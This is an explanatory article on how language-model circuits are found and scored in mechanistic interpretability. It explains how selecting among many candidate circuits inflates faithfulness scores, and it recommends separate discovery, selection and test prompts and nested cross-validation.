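# Validating circuits found by interpretability methods after repeated search and revision

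## Circuits: how they are found and how they are scored

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. For language models, the usual unit of explanation is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour. Researchers seldom find a circuit in one attempt. They choose prompts, a search method and its settings, check the score, then change something and check again, and they publish the version they end up with. Its score therefore depends on the search as well as the model. Validation means separating these two effects, which starts with understanding how people find circuits and what the score measures.

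### A transformer as a graph

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks) then process each position separately. Finally, the model outputs a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

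Each component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which every later component reads. A component's input is therefore the sum of all earlier outputs, so each component's output feeds into every later component. Each of these connections is called an edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019 and the model most often used in circuit research.

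Most circuits are sets of edges, so finding one means deciding which edges to keep. GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 possible sets, which is too many to check, so every search method is some kind of shortcut.

### The IOI task and its published circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which on a single prompt would mean odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong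 one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes, do roughly this. Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition. Induction Heads produce the same signal by a different route, using the output of Previous Token Heads. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

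Two classes of heads fit the recipe less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the model's confidence in the correct answer, perhaps to avoid high loss when the model is wrong, though this is speculation. Backup Name Mover Heads mostly don't move names unless the regular Name Mover Heads are removed.

### Patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a head does these things by interfering with it. The basic experiment, activation patching, uses a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and a corrupted prompt that keeps the structure but removes the answer, for instance by making a third person, Sally, hand over the drink. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves every component's output. They then run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's output, or the signal along one edge, with the saved value. If the logit difference drops sharply,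 that part mattered for telling Mary from John.

Ablation is the general name for replacing a signal in this way, and there are three common replacements.

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value which the component might never output, and later components may rely on its usual average. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of prompts. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
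- Resampling ablation puts in the component's output on one other prompt, usually the corrupted one, so that the component only ever takes a value it really produces on some input.

The effect of mean ablation depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names rather than over IOI prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would have kept the information that a name repeats. Using three unrelated names removed that information but preserved the grammar, including the fact that a name should come next. The choice of ablation therefore partly determines which behaviour the circuit has to explain, and so affects its score.

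Researchers usually find a circuit by ablating one part of the model at a time and checking whether performance on the task drops. They score the circuit by ablating everything outside it at once and measuring how well the model still does the task. A circuit found this way can score badly, because parts that seem dispensable when ablated one at a time can be necessary as a group. In GPT-2 small, ablating any single MLP after the first layer left IOI performance good, but ablating all of them destroyed it.

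### Methods for finding circuits

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by hand, first finding the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) turned this procedure into an algorithm, ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

1. Begin with the whole graph, at the output.
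2. Take one edge that enters the current component and replace its signal with the corrupted one.
3. Measure how much further this pushes the model's predictions from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move on to the next edge, then to the next component back, until the input.

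With a higher τ, ACDC deletes more edges and leaves a smaller circuit. On a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The algorithm is greedy. It tests each edge on the graph that remains after earlier deletions, so the order of testing can change the result, as Conmy and colleagues observed in one case. It is also slow because it has to run the model again for every edge.

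Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the experiment with an estimate. If L is the measure of performance and e is the signal along an edge, the predicted effect of corrupting that edge is

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

which is the size of the change multiplied by how steeply L responds to small changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this number for every edge simultaneously. The method then ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k.

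*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimate with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched human-found circuits more closely than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This result is encouraging for faster circuit discovery, but the success of such a rough estimate also casts some doubt on agreement with human-found circuits as a measure. Syed and colleagues concede that those circuits are imperfect.

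EAP's scores can mislead because they rely on the slope at a single point. If L is flat at the clean signal, EAP gives the edge a score of zero, even if fully corrupting it would wreck the output. For the same reason, EAP cannot use KL divergence, which is at its minimum, with zero slope, when the model is intact. EAP-IG, introduced by Hanna and colleagues, averages the slope over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (IG stands for integrated gradients; five blends are enough in practice). On subject-verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour until they had 1,000 edges; EAP-IG did not have this problem. On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits found by actual patching passed 80%.

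In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat the search as a training problem. They freeze the model and give each edge a mask value z between 0 and 1, so that the edge carries z times the clean signal plus (1 − z) times the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the full model's while pushing most masks to zero. A cutoff, say 0.5, then determines which edges to keep. Because the masks train jointly, Edge Pruning can account for edges that matter only in combination. On a version of IOI with many templates, it found circuits that matched the model as closely as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges.

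Circuit discovery keeps getting faster. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that calculates each component's contribution directly instead of patching during the search, and reports cutting the runtime from hours to seconds.

All of these methods have settings that researchers must choose, including τ, k, the target sparsity, the measure of performance, and the corrupted prompts. Each setting yields another candidate circuit, and a faster method lets researchers produce the next one sooner. Conmy and colleagues describe the normal workflow as choosing a dataset and a level of detail, patching, and then repeating with slight changes until the researchers are satisfied with the explanation. This is a legitimate way to explore, but it makes the researchers' judgment of when to stop part of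 the method.

### The score

Faithfulness is how closely the model's output is preserved when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it in the normalised form that has since become common:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average of a performance measure over the prompts, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The score is 0 if the circuit performs the same as the empty circuit and 1 if it matches the full model.

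The full model's logit difference is 3.56 and the IOI circuit falls short by 0.46, so m(C) is 3.10. Wang and colleagues reported the ratio 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. That equals the normalised score if the empty circuit scores zero, which is roughly what one would expect when the ablation erases both names. If the empty circuit instead scored 0.50 because the ablation left some information about the answer, the same circuit would get (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50) = 2.60 / 3.06, or 85%.

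The score can also exceed 1. If someone drops the Negative Name Mover Heads, which work against the right answer, the smaller circuit might reach a logit difference of 3.92. Its faithfulness would then be 1.10, taking an empty circuit's logit difference as zero. This circuit is better at producing the right name than one that scores 0.87. As a description of GPT-2 small, however, its score is off by 0.10, and it gets that score by omitting heads that the model uses.

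Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that researchers used "faithfulness" for both goals, so they defined a separate metric for each. The first rewards circuits for high performance. The second penalises faithfulness scores above or below 1. Both average over circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that a method's result does not depend on a lucky choice of size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a community competition, keeps both metrics and recommends the second when the aim is to explain the full algorithm. Other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean KL divergence, for which lower is better, so a faithfulness figure needs to be reported with its formula.

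Wang and colleagues introduced two further criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, so the two still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both. It is minimal if every component is needed, meaning that removing it changes the score under at least one condition.

Testing completeness in that sense requires searching all subsets of the circuit, which is feasible only for tiny circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both use a test that needs less compute. It ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and checks that performance collapses.

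### Three claims that sound alike

Papers and their readers slide easily between these statements:

1. This circuit scores well on these prompts.
2. This circuit scores well on the whole task.
3. This circuit is the mechanism that the intact model uses.

A circuit can score well almost automatically on the prompts used to find it. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The search adds neurons to the circuit until the circuit alone restores that probability and the model without it loses the answer. On 15 further prompts, each with its own circuit, 14 circuits restored at least 95% of the original probability within 50 neurons. This shows that small circuits exist for these prompts, but a high score was the condition for stopping the search, so the score alone cannot also serve as a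 test of them. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, researchers before Edge Pruning also evaluated their methods on the same examples that they had used to find the circuits.

A task covers more than any list of prompts, so researchers have to define its scope. IOI could mean the 15 templates or any sentence in which one person gives something to another. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines the difference using variants of the prompt. One variant adds a short sentence, "Mary was happy", just before John hands over the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the method Wang and colleagues described, ruling out the repeated name, leaves no name to choose. They had tried similar sentences on the full model, which chose the wrong name 23% of the time instead of under 1%. The drop in accuracy supports their account, since duplicate detection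 evidently matters. However, their account does not explain how the model still chose correctly 77% of the time, and they say that they do not fully understand what it does in those cases.

A faithfulness score may not reflect the mechanism of the intact model, because every such score comes from an ablated model, and ablating some components can change how the others behave. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to fail when they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. The Backup Name Mover Heads had taken over a function they mostly do not perform in the intact model, so an experimenter who saw only the ablated model would have attributed the behaviour to the wrong heads.

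Even without backups, redundancy can make an incomplete circuit look faithful. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one works. Each sub-circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but a paper that presents only one as the mechanism has missed half of it. Wang and colleagues designed their completeness criterion to detect this problem and applied it to their own circuit. The circuit and the model scored similarly after random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, were removed from both. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the scores differ by up to 3.09, compared with a full-model score of 3.56. A simpler circuit had matched the model more closely on faithfulness, even though its incompleteness was easier to show.

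## How choosing among many attempts inflates a circuit's score

Every score from a limited set of prompts is partly luck. If a researcher draws another hundred IOI prompts, the same circuit will score a little higher or lower than before. Luck can raise or lower a single circuit's score, but a researcher who tries twenty circuits and keeps the highest scorer favors circuits whose scores were raised by luck. The chosen circuit's score therefore tends to overstate its true value, meaning the average it would get over all prompts of that kind. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

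### Where the choices enter

Each step of the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe leaves several choices open.

1. To pin down a behaviour, researchers choose prompts, corrupted prompts and a metric.
2. For the level of detail, they can work with whole attention heads and MLPs, the separate inputs to each head, or single neurons, and they can also treat each token position separately.
3. For the patching, they choose a search method, a type of ablation, a threshold or target size and, for methods that start from random values, a seed (the number that fixes the randomness).

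A specification is one complete set of such choices. Just two options each for the prompts, the corruption, the metric, the level of detail, the search method, the size rule and the seed give 2^7 = 128 specifications.

The choices can greatly change the result. Two of Conmy and colleagues' tests used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. On both, ACDC did poorly when it replaced signals with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. Conmy and colleagues still preferred corrupted prompts in general, because zeros are arbitrary values. Task-specific metrics also gave inconsistent results. ACDC did well with one on Python documentation, but did worse on IOI when it used that task's own metric, the logit difference. Since no setting works best on every task, researchers have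 a good reason to try several.

Trying several metrics is harmless if the researcher chooses one before seeing any circuit's score. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit a model uses to predict whether a living agent or an inanimate cause should come next. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" suggests something like a flash. Before searching for circuits, they compared several metrics and chose the one that most usefully separated the two kinds of sentence in the full model, so the choice could not favour a circuit with a lucky score. If they had found a circuit under each metric and kept the best-looking result, they would have introduced selection bias.

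### Tuning is also search

Hyperparameter tuning tries many circuits, compares them, and keeps the best. Researchers do not always think of it this way, since a program does it and nobody looks at the intermediate results.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clear account of how many attempts it can take to find a circuit. They trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Their pruning method has eight settings, including the learning rate and the penalty on circuit size. They retuned these automatically for each model and task, in 32 rounds of 8 pruning runs, which produced 256 candidate circuits per task, or 5,120 for one model across all 20 tasks. Results were generally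 poor in the first rounds and improved "dramatically" towards the end.

Most of that improvement is probably real, because pruning is a hard optimisation problem and a bad learning rate leaves many unnecessary parts in the circuit. Luck also could not easily explain the main finding, that circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, since both were tuned in the same way. But if a paper called the result "the circuit our method found" without mentioning the 256 attempts, readers could not judge how much luck might have contributed.

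After the automatic choices, Gao and colleagues made more themselves. They picked three tasks to explain in full because they seemed simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each circuit, including removing leftover nodes by hand. This is a sensible way to learn how a circuit works, but it makes the three circuits poor evidence of how understandable the average circuit is.

### Overfitting by the algorithm and by the person

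An algorithm overfits when it adapts to chance patterns in the data. Edge Pruning, for example, may keep some edges only because they happen to help on the training prompts. This is a known risk, and researchers can check for it by scoring the circuit on new prompts.

The person running the algorithm can overfit too. Burfoot (2011) calls this "manual overfitting" in a draft book, *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, and illustrates it with an analyst named Thomas, who wants to predict the yen-dollar exchange rate from economic indicators. Thomas has 500 days of data and a theorem guaranteeing that a rule that fits the data will keep working if it came from a small enough class of possible rules. He finds a rule that fits all 500 days. His boss wants a stronger guarantee, so Thomas tries other classes. Most contain nothing useful, but he eventually finds a good rule in a smaller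 class and reports the stronger guarantee that goes with it.

The guarantee does not hold, because it requires Thomas to choose the class before he looks at the data, and he has in effect searched all the classes he tried. The overfitting came from the decisions between runs, not from an error in his program.

A test set does not automatically prevent this inflation. If the developer checks each version of an algorithm on the test data and keeps the one that does best, the developer has fitted the result to the test data, even if the algorithm used only the training data. Burfoot adds that a whole field can do the same without any one person doing it. If twenty groups each try one specification and only the best result is published, that result is as inflated as if one group had tried all twenty and published the best.

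This is hard to avoid because competent people normally revise their work after a bad result. A researcher who investigates a faithfulness of 0.60 and discovers that the corrupted prompts gave away the answer should fix the prompts. The bias arises because few people search as hard for mistakes after a score of 0.90. Researchers don't always revise to raise the score, however. Gao and colleagues found early on that patching in values from paired prompts made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying to read, so they used the harder test.

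### The size of the bias

Suppose two circuits have the same true faithfulness, and each score is equally likely to be 0.03 too high or 0.03 too low, independently of the other. The higher score is too low only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time. So the higher score is too high three times in four and is on average 0.015 above the truth, even though each circuit's score is right on average.

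This holds generally. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test several versions of a product and launch the winner. It derives the result from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

With K circuits of equal true value f, write the score of circuit i as f + e_i, where the errors e_i are normally distributed around zero with standard error s. The best score is f + max(e_i), so the bias is the average of the largest error. For any positive number t,

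exp(t · E[max e_i]) ≤ E[exp(t · max e_i)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t · e_i)] = K · exp(t²s²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality again. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max e_i] ≤ (ln K)/t + ts²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/s, which leaves

selection bias ≤ s√(2 ln K)

This is an upper limit, and it is loose when K is small. With four independent candidates, the limit is 1.67s, while the expected bias is 1.03s. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn against using the limit as an estimate unless K is large.

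Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a circuit, all with a true faithfulness of 0.80, and scores each on 100 prompts. Faithfulness has a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts, so the standard error of each score is s = 0.30/√100 = 0.03. The team will stop at the first version that scores above 0.85. If the errors are independent, the figures are as follows.

| Versions tried | Expected bias, in units of s | Upper limit √(2 ln K) | Expected best score if all are tried | Chance that at least one exceeds 0.85 |
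|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.831 | 18% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 0.856 | 62% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.875 | 99% |

A team that tries 20 versions has about a 62% chance of a false pass, even if no version has a true score above 0.80. A version that passes will score 0.862 on average. This can happen without anyone doing anything that feels like cheating, because the team only has to keep trying new versions until one passes.

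The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts and shrinks faster with the number of prompts. Going from 20 versions to 100 adds only 0.019 to the expected best score. Going from 100 prompts to 400 halves s, which cuts the bias for 20 versions from 0.056 to 0.028 and the chance of a false pass from 62% to under 1%. IOI prompts are easy to generate from templates, so there is rarely a good reason to use only 100.

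### When versions resemble each other, and when some are better

The 62% figure is calculated as if the 20 errors were independent, but they usually aren't. The team scores all its versions on the same 100 prompts, and a revised circuit shares most of its edges with the one before. If those prompts happen to be easy, every version scores higher.

An error shared by all the versions moves their scores together, so only the errors specific to each version cause selection bias. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the expected best of 20 falls from 0.856 to 0.840, and the chance of a false pass falls from 62% to about 33%. At ρ = 0.9, the expected best is 0.818. The shared error remains, however. If the prompts were easy, all 20 scores are too high, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

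The example also assumes the worst case, in which no version is better than any other. Suppose instead that true faithfulness varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.03, the same as the noise, and that the errors are still independent. The highest-scoring of 20 versions then measures about 0.879 on average, but its true faithfulness is about 0.840, so half of its measured advantage over the average version is real. The overstatement is smaller than before, and the team has found a better circuit than if it had stopped at the first version.

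Choosing the top scorer is therefore still sensible, but believing its score is a mistake. Berman and colleagues separate these two issues. In the example, the best of the 20 versions has a true value of about 0.856, and the top scorer's true value is 0.016 lower. They call this difference regret. The top scorer's score also overstates its own true value by 0.039, which is the error that matters to someone reading a claim about that circuit. In their simulations, the uncorrected scores were the best guide to which option to pick, but often a poor guide to its true value.

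### The smallest circuit that passes

Circuit papers often set a faithfulness threshold and report the smallest circuit that reaches it. This method has its own selection bias, even though giving up some faithfulness for a simpler circuit sounds stricter than reporting the best score.

Suppose a researcher tests circuits of increasing size, with true faithfulness of 0.79, 0.81, 0.83, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89, and stops at the first to score 0.85 or more. Each score has a standard error of 0.03. If chance error raises the 0.83 circuit's score to 0.85 or more, the search stops and the paper reports the inflated score. If the error lowers the score instead, the researcher moves on to the next size and the low score goes unreported. With independent errors, the chosen circuit's true faithfulness is below 0.85 about a third of the time, and its score exceeds its true faithfulness by 0.026 on average.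 Circuits of neighbouring sizes share most of their edges, so their errors will be closely correlated. Even if the errors were identical, the chosen circuit's true faithfulness would be below 0.85 a quarter of the time.

The rule makes the circuit look more faithful than it is and makes the size needed to reach the threshold look smaller. With Gao and colleagues' method, almost all of the distortion from luck is in the size. They trim every circuit until it just meets a fixed target for its error on the task, so all 256 candidates end with practically the same score, and the tuner's preference for small circuits can affect only the number of parts.

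Punzo and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 500 pairs of sentences, tested circuits of a range of sizes, from 30 edges upwards, and took the smallest whose faithfulness reached 0.85. The faithfulness of the chosen circuit was 0.862 for GPT-2 small, 0.921 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.879 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.856 for Qwen 3 4B.

They describe two sets of sentences, the 500 discovery pairs and an evaluation set of between 3,800 and 4,234 pairs, depending on the model. They apparently tested the circuit sizes on the evaluation set, which also supplied the faithfulness figures they reported. If so, they used the evaluation pairs to choose the size, although they had ranked the edges without them.

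Here the inflation probably matters little. If faithfulness varied between pairs as much as in the running example, 4,000 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.005, and the best score among thirty equally good sizes would be only about 0.01 too high. The real standard error may be larger, because the pairs recombine a limited vocabulary (ten groups of 20 nouns and 20 verbs) and so are not 4,000 independent tests. Llama's circuit clears the threshold by a wide margin anyway. Qwen's clears it by less than 0.006, so a different sample of sentences might well have led to a larger circuit. This matters because Qwen's circuit stood out for its small size, with 1.74% of the edges compared with 7 to 13% for the other models.

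### Measurements from self-improvement loops

The formula gives the bias expected under idealised assumptions. Measuring the actual bias requires running a whole search and then scoring the selected candidate on a large amount of data not used in the search. Hu and Tang did this for prompt optimisation, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Their experiments do not involve circuits, but the procedure has the same structure: propose a change, score it on a small set of examples, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat.

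In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters sorted questions by type, sorted banking customers' requests, and solved school maths problems. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four examples of failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 items that the loop had never used. They ran eight repeats of each condition and wrote down their hypotheses before starting.

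With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the 600 fresh items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The banking task is the clearest example. With 16 items, the loops' scores rose by 12.5 points on average, due entirely to selection bias, while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

Hu and Tang also checked the theory against the first round, before reuse of the items could complicate the comparison. The formula they tested accounts for correlated errors, real differences between candidates, and the loop's rule of adopting only apparent improvements. With 16 items, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and they observed 9.1. With 64 items, it predicted 3.8, and they observed 3.2. The predictions were close only on average, and individual tasks were off by several points. Hu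 and Tang made this comparison after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the registered results.

In later rounds with 16 items, the overstatement did not keep growing by 9 points each time. Changes made after an earlier success overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 from the formula for fresh items, probably because a lucky instruction's high score is hard for later instructions to beat. The same could happen with circuits. If the current version is truly worth 0.80 but scored 0.86, a revision that is truly worth 0.83 will usually look worse. This would limit the inflation but also cause real improvements to be rejected. Hu and Tang could not establish how often that happened.

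The bias also appears outside their own loops. They tested GEPA, a published prompt optimiser that returns whichever instruction scored highest on a validation set. With 16 validation items, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on the banking task, when the real gain was 1.2. MIPROv2, another optimiser, overstated the gain on that task by 6.6 points.

How much of this applies to circuits depends mostly on the standard error. An answer to a banking request is either right or wrong, so single items vary a lot, and with 16 of them the standard error can reach 0.125. With 256 items it is at most 0.031, about the same as in the running example, and the measured inflation of 1 to 5 points is roughly comparable to the 5.6 points calculated for 20 independent versions. A faithfulness score that varies less between prompts needs fewer of them to reach the same standard error. But if the team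 in the example had used 16 prompts instead of 100, its best version would score 0.94 on average, even though its true value is 0.80.

Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change: significance tests, a threshold calibrated on earlier runs, and a rule that confirmed each winner on the other half of the selection set. None reliably produced better final instructions than taking the top scorer. However, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is sampling noise, and it is still about as large as the gains that many of these loops achieve.

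## Separate prompts for discovery, selection and final test

Circuit researchers can remove the average bias from a reported score as Hu and Tang did, by testing on data that played no part in the search. They need to set this data aside before they begin, which usually means dividing the prompts into three sets.

### Why two sets are too few

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Define the behaviour and divide the prompts into a discovery set, a selection set and a sealed test set.
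2. Run each search method, with each of its settings, on the discovery set to produce candidate circuits.
3. Score the candidates on the selection set, revise them if necessary, and choose one.
4. Fix everything that affects the score, including the list of edges, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the code.
5. Score the chosen circuit once on the sealed test set and report the result, good or bad.

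The final score is right on average because the test prompts had no effect on the choice. In the earlier example, the best of 20 versions averaged 0.856 on the selection prompts, but it would average 0.80, its true faithfulness, on 100 unused prompts. A single test score would still have a standard error of 0.03, so the test set also needs to be large. With 900 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.01.

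Circuit papers often use only two sets of prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual practice, in which researchers rank the edges on one set and then take the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on a held-out set. The circuit's size depends on the held-out prompts, so they are a selection set. They are also a selection set if a researcher uses them to pick a threshold or to decide between ACDC and EAP-IG.

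A researcher could instead make these choices on the discovery set and save the second set for the test. The final score would then be unbiased, but the choices would be worse, because comparing candidates on the prompts used to find them tends to favour whichever has overfitted most.

Two sets of prompts are enough when nobody uses scores to choose settings such as the discovery method or circuit size. For their main comparisons, Rai and colleagues use one discovery method and keep the top 5% of edges in every circuit, so they need only a discovery set of 600 prompts and a test set of 200 for each version of a task.

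### The protocol of *Circuit Condensation*

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, applied the three-way split to a search that makes dozens of decisions. Instead of looking for a small circuit in a fixed model, the method trains the model to carry a behaviour through fewer edges. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights. A program called the controller repeats these steps:

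1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG and cut the lowest-scoring 30%.
2. Train the adapter so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's predictions.
3. Keep the cut if task accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by no more than 5% on other material.
4. Otherwise, undo the cut and try one half as large, down to 5% of the edges.

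Each combination of model and task had 2,000 training, 2,000 validation and 1,000 sealed test examples. The controller used the training examples as the discovery set, to rank edges and train the adapter. It used the validation examples as the selection set, checking every proposed cut on all 2,000. The median run made 32 decisions based on the validation examples, and the longest made 52. For the main results, Senthil Kumar evaluated each final circuit once on the test set.

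The 96 final circuits came from four tasks, eight models and three seeds. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, Python documentation, and induction, in which the model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. Under one criterion, a circuit passed if its accuracy was no more than 0.05 below the original model's. All 96 passed on the validation set, as expected, because the controller rejects circuits that do badly there. On the sealed test set, 91 passed. The other five, all on induction, missed the threshold by a median of 0.009.

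Some misses would occur without any selection bias. For a circuit with an accuracy of about 0.93, the standard error is 0.008 on the test set (√(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000)) and 0.006 on the validation set, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.010. If a circuit's validation score equals the pass mark, its test score will fall below the mark about half the time. If ten circuits were at the mark and the other 86 were well above it, five would miss on average.

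Such misses are also most likely on induction, where accuracy determined when the search stopped and some circuits finished very close to the pass mark. Gemma 3 4B gets about 95% of induction prompts right, which puts its pass mark near 0.90, and its median circuit scored 0.90. By contrast, the median IOI circuit had an accuracy of 0.978, well above a pass mark of about 0.946. On agreement and documentation, the perplexity limit often stopped the search before accuracy became a problem.

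But chance probably doesn't explain all the misses. According to the published settings, the controller applied its accuracy threshold to a lower 95% confidence limit. If so, a circuit needed a validation score about 0.009 above the threshold, and one that only just qualified would fall below the threshold on the final test about 17% of the time. It would take about 29 such circuits to produce five misses on average, but there were only 24 induction circuits, and the median one was well above the threshold. Selection bias from the repeated decisions could account for the rest, but even 32 independent attempts of equal quality would inflate the best validation score by only about 0.012, and the controller's attempts overlapped heavily.

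Five misses are too few to settle this, especially since the three seeds for each model share their test prompts, so one unlucky draw of prompts can make all three miss. The average difference between validation and test accuracy over all 96 circuits would measure the inflation more directly than the number of passes, which depends too much on how many circuits happened to stop near the pass mark.

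Senthil Kumar also used the test set for later analyses. One analysis tested every subset of the edges in 19 small circuits, 5,952 subsets in total, on 200 test prompts to see whether a smaller circuit would pass. With so many subsets and so few prompts, some may have passed by luck. The search found unnecessary edges in eight circuits but may have overstated how many there were. In the other 11, no smaller subset passed. That result is more robust to selection bias, because luck would have made a smaller subset more likely to pass.

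### Nested cross-validation

IOI prompts are easy to produce, so setting aside 1,000 of them is not a problem. Handwritten sentences are harder to replace, and a task may have only a handful of templates. With so few examples, a single split can also give an unusually easy or hard test set. Cross-validation addresses both problems by dividing the data into parts, called folds, and using each fold in turn as the test set. Nested cross-validation adds an inner round of folds for choosing the settings.

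Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used nested cross-validation to study how well surveys from a child's first nine years predict 484 outcomes at age 15 (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, 2026). They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome, chose among them with five inner folds and evaluated the choices with five outer folds.

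The same algorithm works for circuits.

1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining prompts into five inner folds.
3. For each setting, find a circuit on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Repeat until each inner fold has served once for scoring, then average the five scores.
4. Choose the setting with the best average and use it to find a new circuit on all the prompts outside the outer fold.
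5. Score this circuit on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other four outer folds and report the average of the five outer scores.

Researchers can use the inner folds to choose only between settings that share a scoring rule. A logit-difference score of 0.90 and a KL divergence of 0.20 are on different scales, and a gentler ablation raises scores without improving the circuit. Researchers therefore need to settle on one metric and one ablation for scoring before they start.

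#### What to publish

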